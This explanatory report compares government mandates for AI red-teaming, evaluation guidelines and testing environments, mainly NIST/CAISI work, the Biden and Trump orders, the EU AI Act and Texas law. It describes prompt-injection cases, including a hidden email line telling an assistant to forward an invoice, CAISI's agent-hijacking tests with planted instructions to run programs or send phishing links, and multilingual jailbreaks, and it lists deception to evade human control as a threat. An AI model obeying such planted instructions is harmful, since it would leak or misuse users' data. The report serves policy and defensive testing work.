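# Government mandates for AI red-teaming, evaluation guidelines and testing environments, compared across jurisdictions

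## What governments order when they order AI testing

Government mandates for AI testing are orders to examine AI models for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Some require a public body to write advice on testing or run the tests itself, while others apply to the companies that build the models. In the United States, President Biden issued a broad set of these mandates in an October 2023 executive order on AI safety. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test them. China, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and some US states have their own arrangements.

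Officials in Washington, Brussels and Austin all write about "red-teaming", "adversarial testing" and "sandboxes", but they do not always mean the same things by them.

### Evaluation, benchmarks and red-teaming

An evaluation is any planned measurement of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. A benchmark is the most standardised kind, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method so that models' results can be compared. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a recent benchmark meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. Scale AI published it through a partnership with the US government's model-testing centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The centre opened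 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, though CAISI is still the more familiar name.

Red-teaming is evaluation by people or programs that act as adversaries. Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads and summarises incoming email. A tester sends the inbox a message containing a line of white text, invisible to a human reader, that tells the assistant to forward the latest invoice to another address. If the assistant forwards it, the tester has found a flaw and tries other wordings, other languages or an attachment. The tester can then turn this work into a benchmark by collecting 200 such messages, running them against every assistant on the market and counting the failures.

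Agencies differ on whose testing counts as red-teaming. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. It said that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do this "most often", which leaves room for testing that involves no attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out how far this departs from the usual security meaning, where a red team imitates an attacker trying to break into an organisation.

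*AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US civilian networks, defines the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". It treats red-teaming as part of ordinary software testing, a discipline more than four decades old, and argues that the features said to set AI apart are not new. Software already had safety risks in 1986, when a flaw in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. That flaw was intermittent and hard to reproduce, as AI failures can be.

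So if the person who sent the trick email works for the company that makes the assistant, the test counts as red-teaming under the 2023 order's definition but not under CISA's. CISA is the outlier here, since *Recital 114* of the EU AI Act accepts "internal or independent external testing" and the Texas law discussed below uses the phrase "red-team testing" without defining it. CISA's definition appeared in a blog post and is not binding, but it shows why readers of any mandate should check whether a company can comply by testing its own product.

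### Three things called a testing environment

The 2023 order also called for "testing environments, such as testbeds". A testbed here means software, data or computing facilities that a public body provides so that others can run rigorous and repeatable tests. In July 2024, NIST released a testbed called Dioptra, a free program that measures how far certain kinds of attack degrade an AI system's performance. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a newer testbed, the AI Technology Evaluation, a service that grades models on exclusive data. The questions are withheld because a model that was trained on them would get a score that overstates its ability.

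A contained test environment, which engineers usually call a sandbox, is a computer set-up that keeps the model under test away from real systems. For the email assistant, it would be a fake inbox of fake invoices with no connection to the outside world. Without it, a successful red-team attack would send somebody's real invoice to a stranger.

Lawyers also use "sandbox" for a legal arrangement. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. It quotes the AI Act, which defines a sandbox as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority" in which a provider can develop and test an innovative system for a limited time. The Texas version emphasises relaxing rules. An admitted firm may test for up to 36 months without a state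 licence it would otherwise need, and the attorney general may not charge it with breaking a rule that the scheme has waived.

### Which models fall under a mandate

A legislature that wants to cover only the most powerful models must identify them before anyone has tested them. Legislatures commonly do this by counting the floating-point operations used in training. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation on numbers in the format computers use to represent the real numbers. Multiplying 3.1 by 2.7, for example, is one operation.

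The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and treats it as posing systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The 2023 US order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The same order also covered large computing clusters, meaning those with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that rate would reach the EU threshold in 10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and the US threshold in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

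Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but it is only a proxy for a model's ability. Better algorithms get more ability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Article 51 lets the European Commission amend the threshold and designate models that fall below it. American policy has since tried the opposite approach. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of systems' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". These tests measure what officials worry about, but they can't be run without access to the model.

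### Who is bound, and what happens on failure

The mildest mandate requires an agency to publish guidance, which nobody has to follow unless another legal instrument makes it compulsory. The 2023 order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, among other documents, but developers were free to ignore them. An agency that misses such a deadline answers to the president and perhaps to a congressional committee, but pays no fine. A mandate issued by executive order also lasts only as long as the president chooses to keep it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

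A government can instead tell an agency to test models itself, as the 2026 order did for cyber capabilities. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the classified tests and a framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The order rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, so the agencies must be ready to test models that developers are free to withhold. The Congressional Research Service warned of coverage gaps if major developers decline to take part.

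Outsiders can do little if the agencies fall short, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. It may even be hard for outsiders to find out whether the agencies have fallen short. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

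Developers face a penalty for failure only when the law binds them. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers that do not comply risk fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, enforceable since August 2, 2026, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026).

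The 2023 US order directed the Commerce Department to make developers of very large models report the results of their red-teaming. Until NIST issued its guidance, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a list of dangers such as biological weapons. Read literally, this required companies to report tests but not to run them, so a company that had tested nothing had no results to report.

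### What a standards body can and cannot do

Much of the American effort runs through NIST, the country's national measurement institute, founded in 1901. *U.S. Standards System*, a guide on the StandardsPortal site, calls it a "non-regulatory" agency. NIST works out how to measure things and publishes what it learns, but it cannot fine a company, order a product off the market or control how other federal agencies use standards.

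The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), not NIST, holds the US seat at the International Organization for Standardization and is in that sense the national standards body. ANSI is not a government agency, according to its *USSS FAQ*. Governments that want AI testing guidance still turn to bodies like NIST because those bodies employ the measurement scientists.

NIST explains its role using building safety as an example. It investigated the collapses of the World Trade Center and of the Champlain Towers South apartment block in Florida, and it makes recommendations based on such investigations. NIST does not write the building code, but groups such as the International Code Council may turn its recommendations into code. AI has worked the same way so far. Congress ordered NIST to produce its AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for finding and handling the risks of an AI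 system, but did not require anyone to follow it, and NIST calls the framework voluntary.

### How voluntary guidance acquires force

The most direct way for governments to make voluntary guidance binding is through procurement. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, observe that organisations face no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, but that procurement rules can make the same expectations a condition of selling to the state. In cybersecurity, defence contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified information must follow NIST's SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements in its second revision, according to Secureframe's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*. These requirements apply through the contracts, since no general statute imposes them on American business. TechTarget raised the same possibility for the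 2026 order, doubting whether a "voluntary" review will stay voluntary for vendors bidding for federal work.

Private contracts can also make NIST's framework binding. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can write the framework into the agreement, then sue the supplier for breach of contract if it skips the testing.

Regulators and legislatures can also cite the document. *Government Use of Standards*, another StandardsPortal guide, gives the example of the US workplace-safety regulator, which incorporated the privately written National Electrical Code into its regulations by reference. More commonly, an agency edits an outside standard and proposes the result as its own rule. Under the softer European approach, a provider that complies with an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to have met the legal duties the standard covers, while a provider that follows neither such a standard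 nor an approved code of practice has to prove compliance another way. Even plain advice matters when its author also enforces the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models as not legally binding, but adds that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Courts can also give published guidance legal weight. In an American negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and published guidance is an obvious source for what a careful firm does. An injured plaintiff can point to a test that NIST recommends and the company never ran, while a company that did run the test can cite the same document in its defense. Neither argument is conclusive. Guidance gains force this way slowly and unpredictably, but without new legislation.

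### The Texas defence

Texas has put several of these mechanisms into one statute, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026. The Act does not require private companies to test their systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirements in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* records that an earlier bill of the same name, from December 2024, would have required developers and deployers to do so. The version that passed dropped that requirement and only prohibits a short list of uses, such as building a system intended to encourage suicide or crime. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

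Section 552.105(e) makes testing a defence. A court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovers the violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing", through feedback from other people, or by following state agencies' guidelines. An internal review also counts if the firm substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI (a companion to the Risk Management Framework) or with another recognised framework.

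Lawyers tend to describe this defence more generously than the text allows. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* tells clients that the Act offers a "safe harbor" for substantial compliance with such frameworks. On the wording of the statute, following NIST only lets a firm rely on an internal review, and the firm must still have discovered the violation through that review. A firm that finds the violation by red-teaming its own system has the defence whether or not it follows NIST.

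It is hard to say how much the defence helps firms. The main prohibitions on private firms depend on intent, so a company that learns from red-teaming that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm has probably not broken the law. The subsection also does not require the firm to repair what it found. Nor does it specify whether the discovery must come before the attorney general's notice, so a court will have to decide. Testing also creates records that the attorney general can demand after a consumer complaint, including the metrics a firm uses to evaluate its system and the limitations it knows about.

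NIST wrote the generative AI profile because the 2023 executive order required it to. That order had been revoked by the time Texas enacted its law in mid-2025. Texas declined to require testing, but it made the profile part of a legal defence. Because the Act refers to "the most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change what a Texas company must do to rely on an internal review by publishing a revision.

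## The 2023 US order that told NIST to write the guidance

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1(a) gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidance and tools for testing AI (Federal Register, 2023). NIST released five resources on the day of the deadline, July 26, 2024. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) lists three finished documents, one draft and one piece of software. The draft was NIST's response to the request for red-teaming guidelines, and NIST does not appear to have finished it since.

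### What the order asked for

The first part of section 4.1(a) required NIST to establish guidelines and best practices, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". NIST had to write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and another to its existing guide on developing secure software. It also had to launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI can do, focusing on abilities that could cause harm, such as in hacking or biology. The order only required NIST to launch this initiative, so it could meet the deadline without publishing any benchmarks.

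The second part required NIST to establish guidelines, including procedures, to enable developers to red-team their models. The order singled out "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards, which makes sense in a rule about red-teaming because red teams test whether safeguards hold.

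NIST also had to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to make testing environments available. Section 4.1(b) gave the Energy Department a larger task with the same deadline: planning evaluation tools and testbeds that covered at least nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats. These had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI systems' abilities, so the drafters evidently expected later models to have abilities that tests built for 2023 models couldn't assess. The department had to carry out the plan only as far as the law and its budget allowed.

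By early December 2026, the tasks that concern testing stood as follows.

| Task | Deadline | Product | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI companion to the Risk Management Framework, 4.1(a)(i)(A) | July 26, 2024 | Generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Final since July 2024 |
| Secure-software companion, 4.1(a)(i)(B) | July 26, 2024 | SP 800-218A | Final since July 2024 |
| Initiative on evaluating and auditing capabilities, 4.1(a)(i)(C) | July 26, 2024 | ARIA programme and NIST GenAI challenge | Both continue; ARIA planning manual out in September 2026 |
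| Red-teaming guidelines, 4.1(a)(ii) and (ii)(A) | July 26, 2024 | Guidance on misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1) | Second draft, January 2025; no final version found |
| Testing environments, 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | July 26, 2024 | Dioptra software | Released July 2024 |
| Reports from developers, 4.2(a) | January 28, 2024 | Proposed rule, September 2024 | No final rule found; order revoked |

### The draft on misuse

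The red-teaming guidelines became the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses the companies that first develop a model. It covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help build a weapon, but not accidents. It considers only marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

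The draft sets seven objectives. A developer identifies how people might misuse the model, plans how to manage that risk, and protects the model from theft or other unauthorised access where necessary. It then measures the risk of a planned release and reduces it before releasing the model. After release, it watches for misuse and responds to it, and it discloses how it has done all this. The order called for red-teaming guidelines, but NIST wrote a general method for managing risk, in which red-teaming is one way to measure it.

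NIST chose the wider scope because a model's answers are only part of what leads to harm. Somebody who gets correct instructions for a chemical weapon still needs the materials, and NIST points out in the draft that existing controls on those materials may matter more than the model does. It also notes that a simple benchmark may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic testing fails to confirm. A developer that only red-teams its model could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

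The document acknowledges limits on what testers can currently do. Few organisations can match the time, money and expertise of a real attacker, and a realistic imitation may itself be dangerous, for example if it involves trying to make a volatile substance. Governments may closely guard the knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when someone rewords the request, and few techniques exist for checking whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions.

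NIST took comments on the first draft until September 9, 2024. The AI Alliance, an industry group, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft, which came out days before President Trump took office. Comments on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025, almost two months after Trump revoked the order. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later step and describes NIST as "processing consultation".

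### The finished documents and Dioptra

NIST finalised the generative AI profile by the deadline. It adapts the Risk Management Framework to the risks of generative AI, such as disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to a chatbot, and suggests what organisations can do about them. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* highlights the suggestion to have a protocol for deactivating a system when necessary. A company can use the profile as a checklist when deciding what to test. The secure-software companion, SP 800-218A, covers how developers should build generative AI systems.

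Dioptra was NIST's main contribution to the task on testing environments. A team could use it to test a program that recognises road signs, for example, by comparing the program's accuracy on ordinary photographs with its accuracy on copies that an attacker has subtly altered. If accuracy drops from 95% to 40% under the attack, the team can then check how much of that loss a proposed defence recovers.

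Free software such as Dioptra counts as a testbed under the order, but users still have to supply their own model, data and computers. A university lab that cannot afford to run a very large model therefore still cannot test one with Dioptra.

### ARIA and its pilot

NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in May 2024, a month after its GenAI challenge, which tests systems that generate content and systems that try to detect it. NIST says in an FAQ that it publishes the results of its evaluations but lets ARIA's participants keep their submissions anonymous. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number often can't describe how well an AI system performs. ARIA therefore tests each application at three levels, which NIST explained to its volunteers in slides.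 Model testing checks whether the application can do what its maker claims. Red-teaming tries to make it fail, and field testing looks at what happens when people use it normally.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Testers used them in three deliberately harmless scenarios, which involved discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals around a user's diet, and planning trips. NIST (2025) chose these scenarios to stand in for more serious risks. A chatbot that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private or dangerous information, and a false travel route stands in for any false but confident-sounding output.

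The model testers used fixed scripts, which included a request for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. The red teamers had to break the applications' guardrails (the rules on what an application may and may not tell the user), for instance by getting driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers used the applications and filled in a questionnaire. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation, so an application could not pass by refusing to answer anything.

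Seven annotators then reviewed 508 dialogues. In a first set of judgements, they found a guardrail violation in 185 cases and none in 445, and could not tell in 111, about 15% of the cases in which they addressed the question. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, they found violations in 49 of 267 judgements, or 18%. The annotators had this much trouble deciding whether a chatbot had spoiled a television series, and it is surely harder to decide whether a model has given real help to a weapon-maker.

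NIST combined the annotators' labels with the testers' impressions into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. It published three examples.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

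Application A's red-teaming score is the average of 3.52 from the annotators and 2.24 from the red teamers themselves. The overall score is the highest of the three levels. Averaging them would have given application C 4.2 instead of 6.3, because it did badly on the scripts but much better with real people. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 51 red teamers and 19 field testers for these scores, notes that C's high score came from small samples. It also warns against ranking the models, because the method did not yet measure uncertainty and each model had a different task. The pilot showed that the procedure works from start to finish, but it did not show which application is safer.

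### The red-teaming exercise that NIST never reported

Most of the pilot's red teamers came from the public. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI testing, ran an online event with NIST in September and October 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Several of its authors worked for Humane Intelligence, so in writing favourably about such events they were partly assessing their own work.

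The organisers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise that October, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Four model owners submitted systems. In a rare practical test of NIST's advice, the red teamers attacked these systems under six of the risk categories in its generative AI profile, and also judged how useful the profile was as a guide to red-teaming.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, states that participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when people asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Some categories in NIST's profile were reportedly too vague to use.

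NIST never published the report. One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting the date, January 2025, and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive remains an allegation. The participant's account leaves little doubt that the report exists.

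### The reports that developers had to make

Section 4.2 was the part of the order that bound companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require ongoing reports to the government from companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, a potential dual-use model. The reports had to cover training plans, security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the model had performed in red-teaming. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

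The order's reporting section required companies to report red-team results "based on guidance developed by NIST", which would have let officials compare results across developers. NIST never got past a draft, so companies only had to report the tests they had chosen to run, and officials had no agreed standard for comparing the results.

In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent reporting system in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, covered companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The bureau does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the rule. The proposal was based mainly on the order and the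 Defense Production Act, so the order's revocation removed one of its two main bases. A later president could still use the Act to bring the reports back.

### What the revocation ended and what it left

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order, ending the duty to collect those reports and the instructions to NIST and the Energy Department. The revocation changed little for NIST's finished documents, because they had never bound anyone. A few days later, a second order, whose text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, required officials to look for actions taken under the Biden order that conflicted with the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The second order did not cancel all the earlier work at once.

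NIST could continue because Congress had authorized the work separately. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which added section 278h-1 to title 15 of the U.S. Code, was already the legal basis for NIST's Risk Management Framework, and a president cannot repeal it by executive order. The January 2025 draft on misuse cites the Act before it cites the Biden order. ARIA also continued, and NIST published its pilot report in November 2025, ten months after the revocation.

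The revocation hurt the unfinished work most. The companion documents were complete and Dioptra was available to anyone, while the misuse guidance still depended on officials wanting to finish it. The Act lets NIST write such guidance, but this document no longer had a deadline.

### The AI Action Plan and NIST's later guidance

The Trump administration set out its own tasks in America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted more than 90 recommended actions in the plan, over 25 of which name NIST. Several continue the earlier work, saying that NIST should develop the science of measuring AI, keep up evaluations related to national security, and publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own tests of AI systems. The plan also calls for meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers can share what they have learned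 about evaluation. None of the tasks that NIST quotes has a deadline comparable to the earlier 270-day one.

Other tasks in the plan reflect the change of government. NIST should test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as forthcoming. The Decoder noted the irony that the plan also calls for red-teaming similar to the exercise whose results NIST had withheld.

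The main new guidance on testing is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI released it as a draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the question, run it, and analyse and report the results. CAISI wrote it for technical staff but hopes AI buyers will benefit too. It deals only with automated benchmarks, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. No final version seems to have come out by early December.

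A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers how far to trust a test score. If a model gets 80% on a test of 200 questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200, or about 2.8 percentage points, so a rival's score of 83% may be higher only because of which questions were on the test. NIST recommends a family of statistical models that can separate the questions' difficulty from the AI's ability. It tried the method on 22 frontier models and three well-known benchmarks, and found that in many cases it estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST AI 800-4 covers monitoring after a model's release.

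### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST opened a testbed that fits the 2023 order's description better than Dioptra does. Under the AI Technology Evaluation, outside experts supply a dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it. Developers supply models, and NIST runs the tests itself. According to NIST (2026), the first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

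The programme is still very small. NIST's July 24 road map (NIST, 2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and a public leaderboard that shows the uncertainty of each score, but it has set no dates. Progress depends on its capacity and on how many people volunteer to take part.

Kelley described the programme as focused on safety. The first tasks do not really support that description, since they measure how well a model interprets images. A scientist could use a high score in genomics to choose a model, but the score would not show whether a red team could persuade that model to help with a biological weapon.

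### Is the guidance out of date before anyone can use it?

One objection to all this work is that AI changes faster than a standards body can write, and NIST's own statements support it. NIST concedes in its draft on misuse that best practices for evaluating models "remain in flux", and it has called AI security evaluations "a continuously moving target". When CAISI asked for comments on its benchmark guidance, researchers at Princeton University submitted *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which drew on their recent work on the reliability of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

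ARIA is probably the best example of test results being outdated by the time they are published. Its volunteers attacked chatbots in autumn 2024, and NIST published the results more than a year later. Buyers can learn little from those results about current agents that can take actions such as ordering food.

In practice, NIST has responded by writing about methods that should outlast any particular model. In August 2026 it published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, whose four-stage method lets an organisation design its own assessment for anything from a simple statistical model to an agent. NIST took the same approach with ARIA, following the pilot with a manual in September 2026 on planning similar evaluations. This approach is good up to a point, because the formula for a standard error and the advice to choose a benchmark that fits the question will apply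 equally to next year's models. But general advice leaves developers to work out which attacks to try, which is the part that changes fastest and where small companies most need help.

In 2025, NIST also issued a new edition of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which is intended to give later standards a common vocabulary (NIST, 2025). That year it circulated an outline of a planned international standard on testing, so that outsiders could correct it before NIST wrote the text. By March 2026 it had still released only the outline. This kind of consultation probably improves the documents, but it delays their release.

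The third approach is to replace fixed tests with ones that change. CAISI has built a system that keeps searching for new attacks on a model instead of replaying old ones, and the questions in the AI Technology Evaluation are secret. Secrecy prevents leaks from making a test too easy, but models can still become good enough to answer every question, so NIST will still need a steady supply of harder tasks.

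Draft guidance can still shape what other testers do, at least where they have nothing better. For example, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, referred readers to the draft of NIST AI 800-2 for advice on evaluating agents.

The objection is generally right about specific tests and attacks, but much weaker against guidance on method. NIST's record also suggests a different weakness, that it starts more documents than it finishes. It met the July 2024 deadline with two complete companion documents, but more than 28 months after its first draft on misuse, it still has not published final guidance on red-teaming a frontier model. Faster AI progress does not explain that delay well, since NIST could have published a final version in 2025 and revised it later. Nor does it explain why the people now responsible for revising the generative AI profile have no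 published account of the one exercise that tried it out on real systems.

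## US government testing of frontier models since 2024

CAISI tests frontier models, often before their public release, but no statute requires companies to submit them. For almost two years, testing depended on signed agreements and companies' goodwill. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a second voluntary channel for models that are good at hacking. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, which then shut off its two newest models worldwide.

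### The agreements with developers

The centre, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with its first two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding.

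In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CIO Dive quoted him complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". NIST (2025) described a smaller change, in which the centre would stay inside NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

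The renamed center's new mission was to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Lutnick's examples did not include models that evade human control through deception, a danger listed in the Biden order.

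On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a commercial model's refusal to write attack code doesn't show what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This gives companies access to expertise they can't easily hire, such as knowledge of how a nerve agent or a state hacking operation works.

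NIST's announcements don't mention any requirement for developers to delay a release because of a bad result, or for CAISI to publish its findings. The Congressional Research Service similarly criticized the first two agreements for not providing for public transparency or covering all the frontier companies. The May agreements partly closed the gap in coverage.

### Tests on agents that follow planted instructions

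When an AI assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an email it reads, that is an example of what CAISI calls agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) is probably CAISI's most useful publication for anyone who has to interpret a test score.

CAISI started with AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and, while doing it, comes across data containing a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. CAISI added more harmful instructions, such as downloading and running an unknown program, or emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user is due to meet.

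The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the office tasks, and tested them on held-back office tasks. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which the red teamers had not used in development.

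CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success each time, all 25 attempts would fail in less than one in a billion cases, so the 80% figure means that some attacks hardly ever work, however often someone repeats them. The average doesn't show this, or how much the tasks differ in seriousness, since sending a stranger a harmless email counts the same as stealing and deleting the user's five largest files.

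Gray Swan, a security company, later hosted a public contest, which CAISI describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the sturdier models tended to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold, so a tester with a limited budget would do well to start with the sturdiest model.

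### Tests on Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. The first big report, announced in September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

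Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

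Lutnick said that the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The security gap looks too large to be an accident of the test. The 8% figure for American models is somewhat suspect, though, because CAISI's earlier work on hijacking had shown that familiar attacks can make a well-defended model look more secure than it is. The figure is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of an American model.

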